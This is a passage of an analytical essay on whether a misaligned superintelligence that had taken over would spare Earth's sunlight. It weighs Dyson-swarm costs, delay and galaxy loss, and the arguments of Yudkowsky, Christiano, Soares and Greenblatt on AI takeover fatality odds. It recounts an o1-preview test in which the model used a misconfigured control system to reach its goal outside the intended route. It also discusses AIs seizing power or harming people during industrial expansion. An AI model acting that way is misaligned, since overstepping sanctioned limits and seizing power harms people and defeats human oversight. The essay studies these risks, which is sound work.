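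Even 0.5% is small compared with what an untidy swarm would waste. Wright considers collectors in random orbits that avoid collisions but often shade one another. They would catch a share of the Sun's light equal to

1 − e^(−A / 4πR²)

where A is their total area and R is now their distance from the Sun. If A equalled the area of the whole sphere, 37% of the light would escape. The builder would need about twelve times that area before random losses fell to the size of the moving gap. A builder could avoid this waste by steering its collectors so that they never shaded one another, but then it could also steer them around Earth's light.

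### Heat, industry and the planet itself

A gap in the swarm would restore Earth's daylight, but the swarm's heat would still reach Earth. An otherwise complete swarm that radiated evenly from inside Earth's orbit would roughly double the power reaching Earth and warm it by about 50 K. To limit the warming to 1 K, the builder would have to keep about 99% of the swarm's infrared away from Earth.

According to the supplement, the builder would also have to aim the infrared carefully to avoid cooking Earth. Aiming it need not sacrifice useful energy, since the infrared is waste heat. But radiators that can face only certain ways must be larger or run hotter, so the main drawbacks would be extra material and less efficient machines.

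A builder could make a smaller swarm, such as the partial sphere that Peters proposes, which would turn only 4% of the Sun's output into electricity. Choosing it over a complete swarm would mean giving up far more than a billionth of the Sun's output. But Peters also had to fit the design to the available silicon, so the 4% is not a limit set by Earth's climate. A complete sphere at 10 AU would warm Earth about as much as the partial one, but it would need some 100 times the panel area.

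Restraint on Earth could matter more. The supplement notes that an AI would start here, where it could boil the oceans to cool its computers. If it limited its waste heat to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, it would warm the planet by less than 1 K and could still use 60 times as much energy as people do now. An AI with no concern for people might raise its waste heat to 181% of absorbed sunlight, which would bring the surface to the boiling point of water.

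Those two levels are about 7.5 doublings apart. If all growth stopped at the lower level, the builder would lose five years at eight months per doubling, or 22 weeks at three weeks per doubling. The real delay would probably be shorter because industry could keep growing in space and because many machines would fail before the oceans boiled.

Giving up Earth's material would be a smaller sacrifice. Earth has about half the combined mass of the four inner planets, but half of Mercury would be enough for a Dyson swarm. Probes to other galaxies would need even less. The heaviest of Armstrong and Sandberg's plans for 30-gram payloads uses 1.5 billion probes of 15 tonnes each, and Mercury has 14 billion times their combined mass. Launching material from Mercury also takes less energy, about 9 megajoules per kilogram compared with 63 from Earth. The main advantage of Earth's material is that the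 AI would already be on Earth.

### What a delay would cost

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that an AI would probably lose mainly time by keeping people alive. He estimates that doing so would delay its industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

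How much the AI would give up depends on what it preserves. Leaving Earth's environment intact would use more of the AI's resources than moving people into shelters, though still probably less than a billionth of them. Shelters would take more than keeping people only as "uploads", which are copies of their minds running on computers. Greenblatt suggests that uploads might take about a trillionth.

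The expansion of the universe is speeding up and carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so a probe that leaves next year can never reach some galaxies that a probe leaving today could. The limit of what a probe can reach is called the event horizon, which *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article, defines as the distance light can travel between now and the end of the universe. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a telescope image, are already beyond it.

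The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, a loss of about three galaxies. A month's delay would therefore put about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total, or a quarter of a galaxy, out of reach.

These numbers support Greenblatt's conclusion if the delay is as short as Greenblatt thinks. At a fifth of a billionth per year, losing a full billionth would take five years. The length of the delay is much less certain. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and gives no calculation for the one-month estimate, and Paul Christiano's similar figure was also a guess. The heat limit would cause a five-year delay if industry doubled every eight months and nothing grew in space, so losing a billionth is possible if industry grows slowly.

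The loss of three galaxies a year assumes travel at the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at half that speed could reach only 116 million galaxies, so a builder using them would lose roughly one every 40 years. Ord finds that the fraction lost each year is similar at any speed above 2% of light speed. He also cautions that these limits may not hold if the expansion of the universe stops accelerating.

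An AI that never left the Solar System would lose sunlight by waiting, but no galaxies. The Sun will shine steadily for about another five billion years, so a year's delay would waste about one part in five billion of its remaining light. By coincidence, an AI expanding beyond the Solar System would lose about the same fraction of the galaxies it could reach.

Ord's figures imply that thousands of stars slip out of reach every second, so an AI that did leave would lose more by delaying its departure by a millisecond than by letting people keep the entire Sun forever.

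All of this assumes a patient AI. Greenblatt makes exceptions for AIs that care much more about the near future and for AIs caught in an industrial race. If an AI valued each year 5% less than the one before, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped to gain by about 0.4%. That loss is more than 200 million times what a patient AI would lose.

Risk could also matter more than delay. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that each second of delay in colonising our supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential human lives. Bostrom still concludes that people who want those lives to exist should put safety ahead of speed, because lowering the risk of never colonising by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

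An AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible could reason the same way. If sparing people raised its chance of total failure by one in a billion, its expected loss of galaxies would be 60 times the loss from a month's delay. But if attacking people were riskier than sparing them, it could expect to gain more galaxies by sparing them.

### Early and late costs

How much an AI gives up by sparing Earth also depends on how much it already has. The LessWrong post *the astronomical sacrifice dilemma* imagines a superintelligence that wants to create as much human value as possible. Even this AI faces a trade-off early on, because its resources are limited and those needed to support the people already living on Earth cannot be used to speed up its expansion.

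The 800 gigawatts that run human bodies are about 4% of the power people use today. An AI with only today's power stations would notice losing 4%. The table shows how quickly the share falls as an AI's power supply grows, using Ord's estimates for the last two rows.

| Power the AI controls | Earth's sunlight as a share | 800 gigawatts as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Today's human energy use (2 × 10¹³ W) | Almost 9,000 times as much | 4% |
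| As much as all of Earth's sunlight (1.7 × 10¹⁷ W) | 100% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% of the Sun's output | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| All of the Sun's output | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The Milky Way's starlight (4 × 10³⁷ W) | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| The reachable universe's starlight (4 × 10⁴⁶ W) | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |

The oceans lose their value to an expanding AI just as fast. They are an enormous supply of coolant for an AI confined to Earth, since boiling them away would absorb as much heat as the human economy, at its present size, would give off in nearly six million years. A complete swarm would collect that much energy in about ten seconds.

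The usual figure therefore describes the end of the process, when the AI would give up the least by sparing Earth. People would first have to survive the years when Earth's surface, water and factories were most of what the AI had. An AI could keep people alive through that period by moving them into shelters once it had the industry to build them. Greenblatt notes that it might then boil the oceans anyway, which would destroy Earth as people know it even if they survived.

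### Does the fraction matter, or the amount?

Some critics object that the fraction is the wrong measure. A billionth of the reachable universe is still about 20 galaxies, and a month's delay means losing tens of billions of stars. The supplement makes a similar point about energy. However much power an AI had, it would spend 800 gigawatts on people only if it cared about the result more than anything else it could do with those 800 gigawatts.

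Ord argues instead that the relative loss is what matters for most purposes. A civilisation should wait a year if doing so would make its spacecraft one part in five billion faster, even though it would lose three galaxies in the meantime.

Some simple algebra shows where they differ. Let V(X) be the value an AI places on having resources X, let c be the cost of sparing people, and let w be the value it places on their survival. It gains by sparing them if

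w > V(X) − V(X − c)

If the AI values each additional galaxy as much as the last, then V(X) = vX for some constant v, and the right-hand side is vc. This depends only on the absolute amount given up, c, and not on the total, X. If extra resources matter less to the AI the more it has, for example if V(X) = k ln X, the right-hand side is about kc/X. It then depends on the fraction given up, c/X, and a very small w is enough.

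The objection is therefore correct for an AI that values resources in the first way. Ord's example doesn't answer the objection for that AI, because the benefit of faster spacecraft grows with the number of galaxies, while the survival of eight billion people is worth the same however many galaxies there are. The objection fails for an AI that values extra resources less as it gains more, or one that sets aside a fixed share for minor aims. We can't tell from the size of the universe which kind of AI people would face.

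The absolute amount an AI gives up by sparing Earth also falls with time, though not to zero. Once its probes have left, it no longer loses any galaxies by sparing Earth, but it still gives up the sunlight it leaves for Earth and whatever it takes to keep Earth cool.

The table lists the costs separately because they overlap and cannot simply be added up. For example, a limit on industry is one cause of the delay.

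| Cost | Size | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power for eight billion human bodies | 800 gigawatts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output | No losses in producing food |
| Earth's natural sunlight | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | Other collectors catch all the light that misses Earth |
| A gap that follows Earth | About 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's output | Shell at 0.5 AU, and nothing catches the stray light |
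| A permanently clear band | Nearly 0.5% of the Sun's output | Shell at 0.5 AU, and nothing catches the stray light |
| Keeping the swarm's heat off Earth | Extra radiators able to divert about 99% of the infrared that would reach Earth | Complete swarm inside Earth's orbit, with warming held to 1 K |
| Limiting industry on Earth | 22 weeks to 5 years of delay | 7.5 lost doublings of three weeks to eight months, with no growth in space |
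| Leaving Earth's material alone | Half the mass of the inner planets, but none that a swarm needs | The AI can mine Mercury |
| Delay from keeping people alive | Probably under a month, or 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of reachable galaxies | Greenblatt's guess, for a patient AI that is not in a race |
| Leaving Earth's environment intact | Probably under a billionth of long-run resources | Greenblatt's guess, which allows up to about five years of delay |

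## Why might a tiny cost still go unpaid?

An AI might lose almost nothing by sparing the Earth and still not do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote his 2024 essay about the Sun to make this point, in response to effective accelerationists who reason that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) attributes an earlier version of this reasoning to the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued in 2015 that resources are too abundant for powerful AIs to bother with humanity.

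### The argument step by step

With its unstated steps filled in, Yudkowsky's argument runs as follows:

1. At least one superintelligence will have a use for more energy, however much it already has.
2. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would cost that superintelligence some energy.
3. It gives no weight to human survival, or to anything else that depends on a sunlit Earth.
4. Nobody can pay it or force it to leave the light alone.
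5. An agent does not accept a cost, however small, for the sake of something to which it gives no weight.
6. Therefore it will not leave the Earth its sunlight.

The Solar System is so large that an AI would give up little by leaving Earth its sunlight, but it would still give up something. The size of the Solar System would protect Earth only if there were so much sunlight that every AI had all it could use before taking ours.

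Yudkowsky uses the example of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion at the time. The Earth's share of the Sun's output, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, corresponds to $77 of that fortune. Arnault would never notice the loss of $77, but he won't send it to you just because he could. He might spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and so might somebody with a tiny fraction of his money. Whether he buys the cookie therefore depends almost entirely on what he wants rather than on how rich he is.

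By the inequality in the previous section, an AI gains by sparing people only if their survival is worth more to it than V(X) − V(X − c), the value of what it gives up. An indifferent AI places no value on their survival. As long as V rises with X, however slowly, the loss is positive for every c above zero, so the AI never gains by sparing them. A larger X may make the loss much smaller but cannot reduce it to zero.

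Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove something similar in a simple model. They divide the universe into regions and add up the value an agent places on the state of each one. The agent is indifferent to a region if that value stays the same whatever happens there. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that returns all the resources it uses and yields extra, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than it took to make. If an agent can carry out such a plan in a region it is indifferent to, using only resources it doesn't need elsewhere, the plan never leaves it worse off. The agent is better off if its best plan for the other regions needs the extra resources.

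The paper acknowledges that its theorem is modest, and the theorem treats regions as more independent than real places are. But it does identify the exception, which is an agent with no further use for resources. Such an agent neither gains nor loses by leaving a region alone, so the model doesn't determine what it will do.

### Countless other things cost as little

Arnault's fortune would cover about 2.2 billion gifts of $77. Yudkowsky argues that even if Arnault gave money to random projects until it ran out, he would be unlikely to fund any particular one, because there are many more $77 projects than he could fund. The Sun's output likewise divides into about 2.2 billion shares the size of the one Earth receives. If an AI had a trillion equally likely uses for a share of that size, Earth would have about a 0.2% chance of getting one.

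The uses would not be equally likely. One commenter on the essay wrote a speech in which a distant successor to today's models sees nothing special about humans and complains that every earlier generation of AI would want an Earth too. Another commenter replied that humans are hardly a random candidate, since AI could not have existed without them.

People can notice something and still do nothing for it. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that hardly anyone puts out the small amount of sugar that would keep the nearest anthill well fed. People also don't keep piles of exactly forty-one stones at home, although doing so would take almost no money or effort. Most people have nothing against ants or stones, but they have no reason to go to the trouble.

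People go to some trouble for ants when they have a reason. German law protects red wood ants, so builders there may have to move a nest before they dig, which costs much more than a bowl of sugar. Builders pay because enough Germans cared about the ants to get a law passed. Yudkowsky could accept this example, since it again shows that whether people care matters more than the price.

### Will any AI want all the sunlight?

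Yudkowsky acknowledges that his story depends on some superintelligence going "hard enough" to take all the sunlight rather than stopping at a few gigawatts. He gives several reasons to expect that at least one would.

The simplest reason is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or some start-up would continue. The easygoing AIs would not prevent more ambitious ones from being built, just as people who retire on their first million do not stop others, such as Elon Musk, from pursuing far more.

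A commenter replied that customers don't want unlimited ambition either. A business would rather buy an AI that explains why a goal is out of reach than one that achieves it by outrageous means. This is probably true of most customers, and a reason to expect many restrained AIs. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only one unrestrained AI that the others can't stop.

Yudkowsky's second reason is that developers train AIs to persist. In 2024 OpenAI tested its o1-preview model on a hacking exercise that required it to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to launch a new copy that printed the text. He attributes this persistence to training that rewards a model for noticing mistakes and trying another way. He expects more of it as companies train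 AIs on harder problems, such as curing cancer.

The episode is good evidence that a model can be persistent, but poor evidence that it would keep acquiring more without limit. The model went to surprising lengths to get one piece of text, and nothing suggests that it would have gone on to collect a million more. An AI could be just as persistent at a task that needs only a small power station.

Yudkowsky addresses this gap with more technical reasons. One concerns satisficers, agents that stop looking once an outcome is good enough. Suppose an AI wants only a 95% chance of making a million paperclips. It could meet that standard by building a second AI that makes as many paperclips as possible, and nothing in its goal would count against doing so. This shows that a satisficer isn't reliably safe, but not that it would usually choose this option, since many gentler plans would also be good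 enough.

The other technical reason is that training might leave an AI with a jumble of goals. If it had a hundred goals, each with an independent 95% chance of being limited in scope, the chance that all were limited would be only 0.6%. A single unlimited goal would give the AI a use for every bit of energy.

### Limited goals, diminishing returns and laziness

Some capable programs stop pressing their advantage once they are winning. Yudkowsky cites the chess program Stockfish, which tries to keep every pawn, and says that no equally simple program would play as well while letting pawns go. Commenters gave two examples that count against this. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, often gives away points late in a game that it is certain to win, and finishes half a point ahead. HexHex, which plays the board game Hex, takes more moves than it needs to finish won games. Its developers tried penalising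 slow wins, but this either made no difference or made it play worse.

Both programs learned only to win, by whatever margin. Go programs that learn to maximise their margin reportedly play very aggressively. So skill doesn't always come with a tendency to take as much as possible, and much depends on what the training rewards.

AlphaGo offers little comfort, though, because a game of Go ends and the winner can then be sure of having won. Few goals in the outside world are like that. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, suggests that a superintelligence that only wanted to keep one button pressed might share strategies with one that wanted as many paperclips as possible. More energy and more guards would always make it slightly less likely that something released the button. AlphaGo also gives up points out of indifference rather than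 kindness. An AI that was equally indifferent to sunlight might leave the Earth its share or might block it, depending on which took less effort.

Diminishing returns do not protect people from an AI that is completely indifferent to them. With the logarithmic values in the previous section, the Earth's share of the Sun's output would be worth only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the constant k to an AI that had all the rest. An AI that gives no weight to people would still prefer that tiny gain to leaving them the sunlight.

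An AI that disliked effort might never build a swarm of solar collectors. But once it had decided to build a complete swarm, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would take extra effort, because it would have to time the orbits or turn the collectors.

An AI could use far more energy than humanity does and still leave the Earth almost all of its sunlight. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 19 billion times the power people use today. If an AI captured that much with collectors spread evenly inside the Earth's orbit, our sunlight would dim by 0.1%, about as much as it does over the Sun's eleven-year cycle. But an AI that used far less energy could still ruin the planet by using it on the ground, where 600 times today's energy use would warm the Earth by about 7 K. People could therefore be in danger even if no AI wanted everything.

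At the other extreme, an AI might want the Sun itself as well as its light. The blog post *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of us, and the physical limits on a computer's speed and memory rise with the energy contained in its mass. An AI that dismantled the Sun for computing would have to supply the Earth with artificial light, because there would be no sunlight to let through.

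### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is a careful philosophical challenge to the idea that AIs will take whatever they can. It separates three claims that other writers tend to conflate: that power would help agents with a wide range of goals, that such agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the usual arguments support the first claim but fall well short of the third.

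Money would help the philosopher Thorstad with many aims, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Yudkowsky replies to such examples that nobody has ever offered his easygoing friends the universe, so their apparent lack of ambition proves little. He has a point about ambition, but it doesn't answer the bank example, because plenty of people really could rob a bank and don't.

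Formal work on the question often starts from ignorance about an AI's goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) paraphrases a convergent instrumental goal as one that a rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue. If real AIs resembled random draws, a probability just over half would be more than Yudkowsky's argument needs. But developers train models on human writing and then try, with mixed success, to make them behave well, so they are not choosing goals at random.

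I think Thorstad's bank example does more damage to Yudkowsky's premise of indifference than to his premise about appetite.

 

Thorstad would like the money but doesn't take it, out of concern for other people. The builder of a Dyson swarm might likewise want all the energy it could get and still leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. Conversely, an indifferent builder could block that sunlight without seeking power over anyone.

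### Is Arnault a fair comparison?

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, or 0.06% of his $170 billion fortune. The same share of the Sun's output would light more than a million Earths. But Arnault chooses the causes, and giving to some does not mean he will give to any particular person who asks. An earlier version of the essay used Bill Gates as the example and explicitly addressed his charity. Yudkowsky changed the example because he expected readers to be distracted by it.

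Another objection is that Arnault has to refuse requests for $77 because there are so many of them. Giving $77 to everyone alive would take about $620 billion, more than three times what he had. Humanity, by contrast, would be asking for only one Earth, and the commenter thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. He probably would, but only because he is human and would think it a pity if they died.

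The best objection is that people already have the sunlight and would be asking to keep it, not asking for a gift. A commenter proposed a different story, in which you start a company that makes $77 a year. Arnault takes it over against your will and builds it up until it makes $170 billion a year. You ask him to keep paying you $77 a year as a pension so that you don't starve. Most people would expect him to agree, and would think very badly of him if he didn't.

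The pension comparison better represents what humanity could lose, and it makes the refusal look much worse. It could also change the decision of an AI that cared slightly about people or had absorbed the human idea that taking is worse than not giving, but it would make no difference to an AI that cared about neither. The commenter conceded that what is true of the real Arnault may not be true of a superintelligence.

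Yudkowsky's general reply is that he was claiming only that a large Solar System is no substitute for an AI that cares. If it did care, the Solar System would not have to be large, since a small part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth would be enough to keep everyone alive. He did not mean that Arnault has never done any good, or that the comparison proves that AIs will be indifferent. He complains that people who lose the argument about size switch to saying that AIs will love us like parents, and then go back to size when someone challenges that.

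This is a fair defence of the essay's reasoning but not of its title, which says flatly that superintelligences will not spare the Earth a little sunlight. The text adds the condition that they don't care about us. Some commenters wanted that condition in the title too, and others wished the essay had addressed Paul Christiano's view that AIs might care a little.

### How safe is the assumption of zero weight?

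Yudkowsky is right that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare the Earth's sunlight just because it is a tiny share of the AI's resources. An indifferent AI with any use for the energy would take it whether that share was a billionth or 4 × 10⁻³⁰. But this argument gives no reason to think the AI would be indifferent, a premise he defends elsewhere.

A misaligned AI would not necessarily refuse to make a tiny sacrifice to avoid harming people. Thorstad notes that an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned in a sense, but would pose no threat to the Sun. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This answer shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is much weaker evidence of what a far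 more capable AI would do if it had the chance.

Yudkowsky's picture of an AI with a hundred stray goals also creates a difficulty for his argument. Having more goals makes it more likely that one is unlimited, but also that one involves people. He and Soares doubt that a goal involving people would help, because they expect an AI with preferences about humans would probably not satisfy those preferences in a way humans would like.

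## Would a little concern for humans be enough?

Yudkowsky's argument holds for an AI that gives human survival no weight. Paul Christiano doubts that training would produce such an AI. He thinks many AIs would care at least slightly about human survival or human wishes, and that a weight of even one part in a trillion might be enough to save people.

Christiano gives roughly even odds that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He considers that risk unacceptable, but he disagrees with people who put the odds close to 100%.

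### Why a trained AI might care a little

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean the share of an agent's resources that it would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. This covers any weaker agents that exist, so an AI could be kind in this sense without being especially fond of humans.

He guesses, in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. He argues that people would pay far more than that to help aliens, to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He puts human kindness to weak creatures above one part in a million.

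Humans are only one example, and they may have picked out kindness because they happen to have it. A species that loved art could make the same mistake by expecting its AIs to love art. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, would ask whether the AI will spare it, so the choice of question doesn't bias the answer.

His other reasons come from how developers train AIs. Models learn to imitate people, who are often kind, and developers reward them for at least appearing kind. If an AI's concern for humans had a weight of only a trillionth among its preferences, training would put almost no pressure on it, so nothing would reliably remove it. An AI with a messy collection of preferences would also have many chances to acquire one that favours people.

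Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents, such as our ancestors having to trade favours, living mostly among allies, and using empathy to predict one another. Christiano thinks a long list weakens the argument. If ten unrelated accidents made humans kinder, other minds will have had accidents too, and the combined effect of many small causes tends to vary less than the effect of one large cause. His argument is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that AIs won't be kind, but it doesn't show that an AI's accidents would also make it kinder.

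Christiano does accept one difference between humans and AIs. Evolution shaped our feelings while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes clever. He agrees that an AI would eventually stop being kind if its training included enough cases where kindness was a serious handicap.

Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, agreed with Christiano's comment "approximately in full". Soares had also argued in the post that an AI would kill people to stop them building a rival superintelligence. Shulman replied that the AI could instead assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and estimated that running them would take little energy compared with what the person's body uses.

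### How much concern is enough?

An AI gains by sparing people if it values their survival more than the resources it gives up. One reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it uses. This AI would lose 8 billion units by killing eight billion people, as much as it could gain from 8 million stars.

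Suppose this AI has already sent out its probes and is deciding whether to leave the Earth its sunlight. It would lose only 1,000 units even if it gave up the entire Sun, so it would spare people by a margin of eight million to one.

Suppose the AI has not yet launched its probes, and keeping people alive would delay the launch by a month. The delay would put about a quarter of a galaxy out of reach, or some 25 billion stars, worth 25 trillion units. That is about 3,000 times the value the AI places on everyone's survival, so it would let people die. On these numbers, it would delay the launch by only about a quarter of an hour to keep them alive.

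An AI that set aside a fixed share of its resources for people would behave differently. It would accept a delay of about five years if the share were a billionth, but less than two days if it were a trillionth. A trillionth would be plenty to keep the Earth lit once the AI had spread to other galaxies, but too little for a month's delay at the start. Christiano similarly thinks a billionth would be enough for people to stay alive, but at a trillionth he takes seriously the possibility that an AI would only store people's brain patterns and run them later.

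These examples assume that the AI is patient. An impatient one would need far more concern to accept even a month's delay.

One critic of Greenblatt's notes thinks it is a mistake to infer that an AI that cares slightly about humans would give them a small share of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, unless they want variety, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer a universe with people in it, other things being equal, but still choose an extra galaxy over them every time.

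Greenblatt agrees that a preference of this kind would do nothing for people. The notes are about an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources even after learning how much it could do with them. People often care in this way. Greenblatt points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. This clarifies Greenblatt's claim but doesn't show that training would produce the right kind of caring. Asking an AI whether it would rather people lived wouldn't reveal which kind it has, since an AI with either kind could honestly say yes.

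Much less concern for humans would be enough if an AI needed few resources to satisfy its other wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to give its work a high score, which developers could easily arrange. If such an AI gained almost nothing from another galaxy, even very slight concern for people would be enough. But according to the post, satisfying AIs in this way cannot keep them safe indefinitely. A far more powerful AI might want endless resources to protect its score, like the AI that only wants to keep a button pressed.

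### What are the odds of surviving a takeover?

Greenblatt's estimates all assume that misaligned AIs have taken over, meaning that they have seized effectively all power other than through deals with humans that they mostly keep. In that case, Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% and expects about half of the people alive at the time to die.

"Death" here includes changing people drastically without their informed consent, and uploading them unless they agreed or would accept it on reflection. "Extinction" means that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

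| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

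The estimated risk from industrial expansion depends most on whether AIs care even slightly about keeping people alive. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that they have at least a small motive to do so, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, which makes it about 70% likely that the motive exists and works. Greenblatt also gives a 30% chance of a larger motive, above one part in a thousand, which would overcome most of the obstacles. After allowing for this and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, Greenblatt puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of people at 25%.

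Apart from impatience and competition among AIs, Greenblatt gives a more ordinary reason why a small motive might fail. People and organisations rarely do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. An AI might likewise have a real but slight wish to keep people alive and never get around to acting on it. Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely.

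The result depends most on the 85% figure. The reader who invented the AI with a value for each star thinks there is at most a 10% to 15% chance that AIs would care even a little. Combining that figure with Greenblatt's 20% failure rate raises the chance that expansion kills a large share of people from 25% to about 90%. No experiment or historical record establishes the true figure, and Greenblatt has lowered a 2023 estimate that put the chance of extinction after a takeover at one in three. The estimates are most useful for showing where people disagree.

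Much of Greenblatt's 85% comes from reasons other than kindness. An AI might keep people alive, or store their brain patterns, in case it later met aliens who would pay for them. It might suspect that it was in a simulation run by someone testing how it treated its creators. Some writers also propose "acausal trade", in which two civilisations that can never communicate help each other because each predicts that the other will do the same. Soares finds a sale to aliens plausible but is much more sceptical of the stranger proposals. Civilisations friendly to humans might also be too rare to offer much. Even if a deal worked, the buyers might be content with stored brain patterns, which need no sunlight. Greenblatt gives roughly even odds that kindness alone would be enough. If the other reasons were worthless, the chance that expansion kills a large share of people would be about 60%.

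### Would the concern be for living people?

Soares thinks making an AI care a tiny bit about humans is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", if the concern has to last as the AI becomes more capable and reflects on its values. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he doubts that keeping the present population alive would be the best way to satisfy that concern.

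He illustrates this with fish. If $5 could give all the world's fish what they want, he might pay it, but he would rather spend the same $5 on helping them develop into creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, an AI with a trillionth of its resources to spend on people might prefer to create improved versions of them. Reducing the resources needed to spare people wouldn't solve this problem, because the replacements might need just as few.

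In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares develop the objection by arguing that an AI's small preferences would interact with its other preferences. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might also make changes. It might grant every wish, and humanity would die the first time someone wished for it. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

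These examples illustrate the many ways to care about people badly; they are not predictions of what an AI would do. They are a good argument against expecting a happy future, but a weaker one against expecting people to survive, because in several of them people are still alive, though confined, manipulated or badly governed. The objection supports predicting extinction only if most AIs would change people so thoroughly that the originals died. Soares leans towards that view, but was not sure he would put its probability above 90%. After arguing with Christiano, he moved somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep people and alter them.

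Christiano replies that someone who wants to help a weaker creature will usually try something else if they learn that it hates the proposed help. People can say that they don't want to be killed or replaced, so an AI could avoid the worst mistakes without working out humanity's ideal future. Leaving people alone is also a fairly simple way to respect their wishes. This is a good answer if the AI cares about what people want, but not if it merely likes having happy, human-like minds around.

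Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks that even a concern for people's wishes might not survive enough reflection. A person from an earlier age might be shocked that we set nothing aside for the gods in the sky, but we don't feel cruel for neglecting them because we no longer think in those terms. A superintelligence might come to see "the wishes of existing agents" as a similar confusion. Christiano doubts that humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had long enough to think about it. Neither can test his view on a mind that has reflected that long.

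Soares's comparison with the whole alignment problem also treats two questions as one. Even if developers find it extremely hard to give an AI a small, lasting concern for humans on purpose, one could appear by accident, just as human kindness arose without anyone aiming for it. But nobody can count on that concern if it can only arise by accident.

### Small cruel preferences

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asks why an AI that picked up a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also pick up a trillionth of human cruelty. It might enjoy watching its enemies suffer, or having power over the weak. Dai might prefer a misaligned AI that killed everyone to one that kept people alive for those purposes.

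A powerful AI would need very few of its resources to keep people alive or to torment them, so a tiny motive could be enough for either. When the two motives conflict, the outcome depends on which is stronger. If the kind motive were a billionth of the AI's total motivation and the cruel one a trillionth, people would probably be fairly safe. If the sizes were reversed, leaving the Earth its sunlight might be the worst thing the AI could do to people, because it could keep them alive to be tormented.

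Christiano accepts that AIs might have preferences about humans that conflict with our own, and he includes this in his even odds of mass death. But he expects spite to be rarer in AIs than in people. Spite can help an animal deal with rivals, but he can't see how it would help an AI in training. Dai suggests that spite might arise if developers trained AIs to compete against one another or tried to teach them a sense of justice. Both are possible, so the argument from training favours kindness but doesn't rule out cruelty.

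*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* considers a similar question about people. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what someone would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The post argues that a ruler would need only a tiny amount of concern about suffering to avoid causing it by accident, because there would nearly always be another way to reach the same goal. It treats the desire to torture one's enemies forever as the strongest objection, and a little concern may not be enough to prevent such deliberate harm.

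### What have humans spared?

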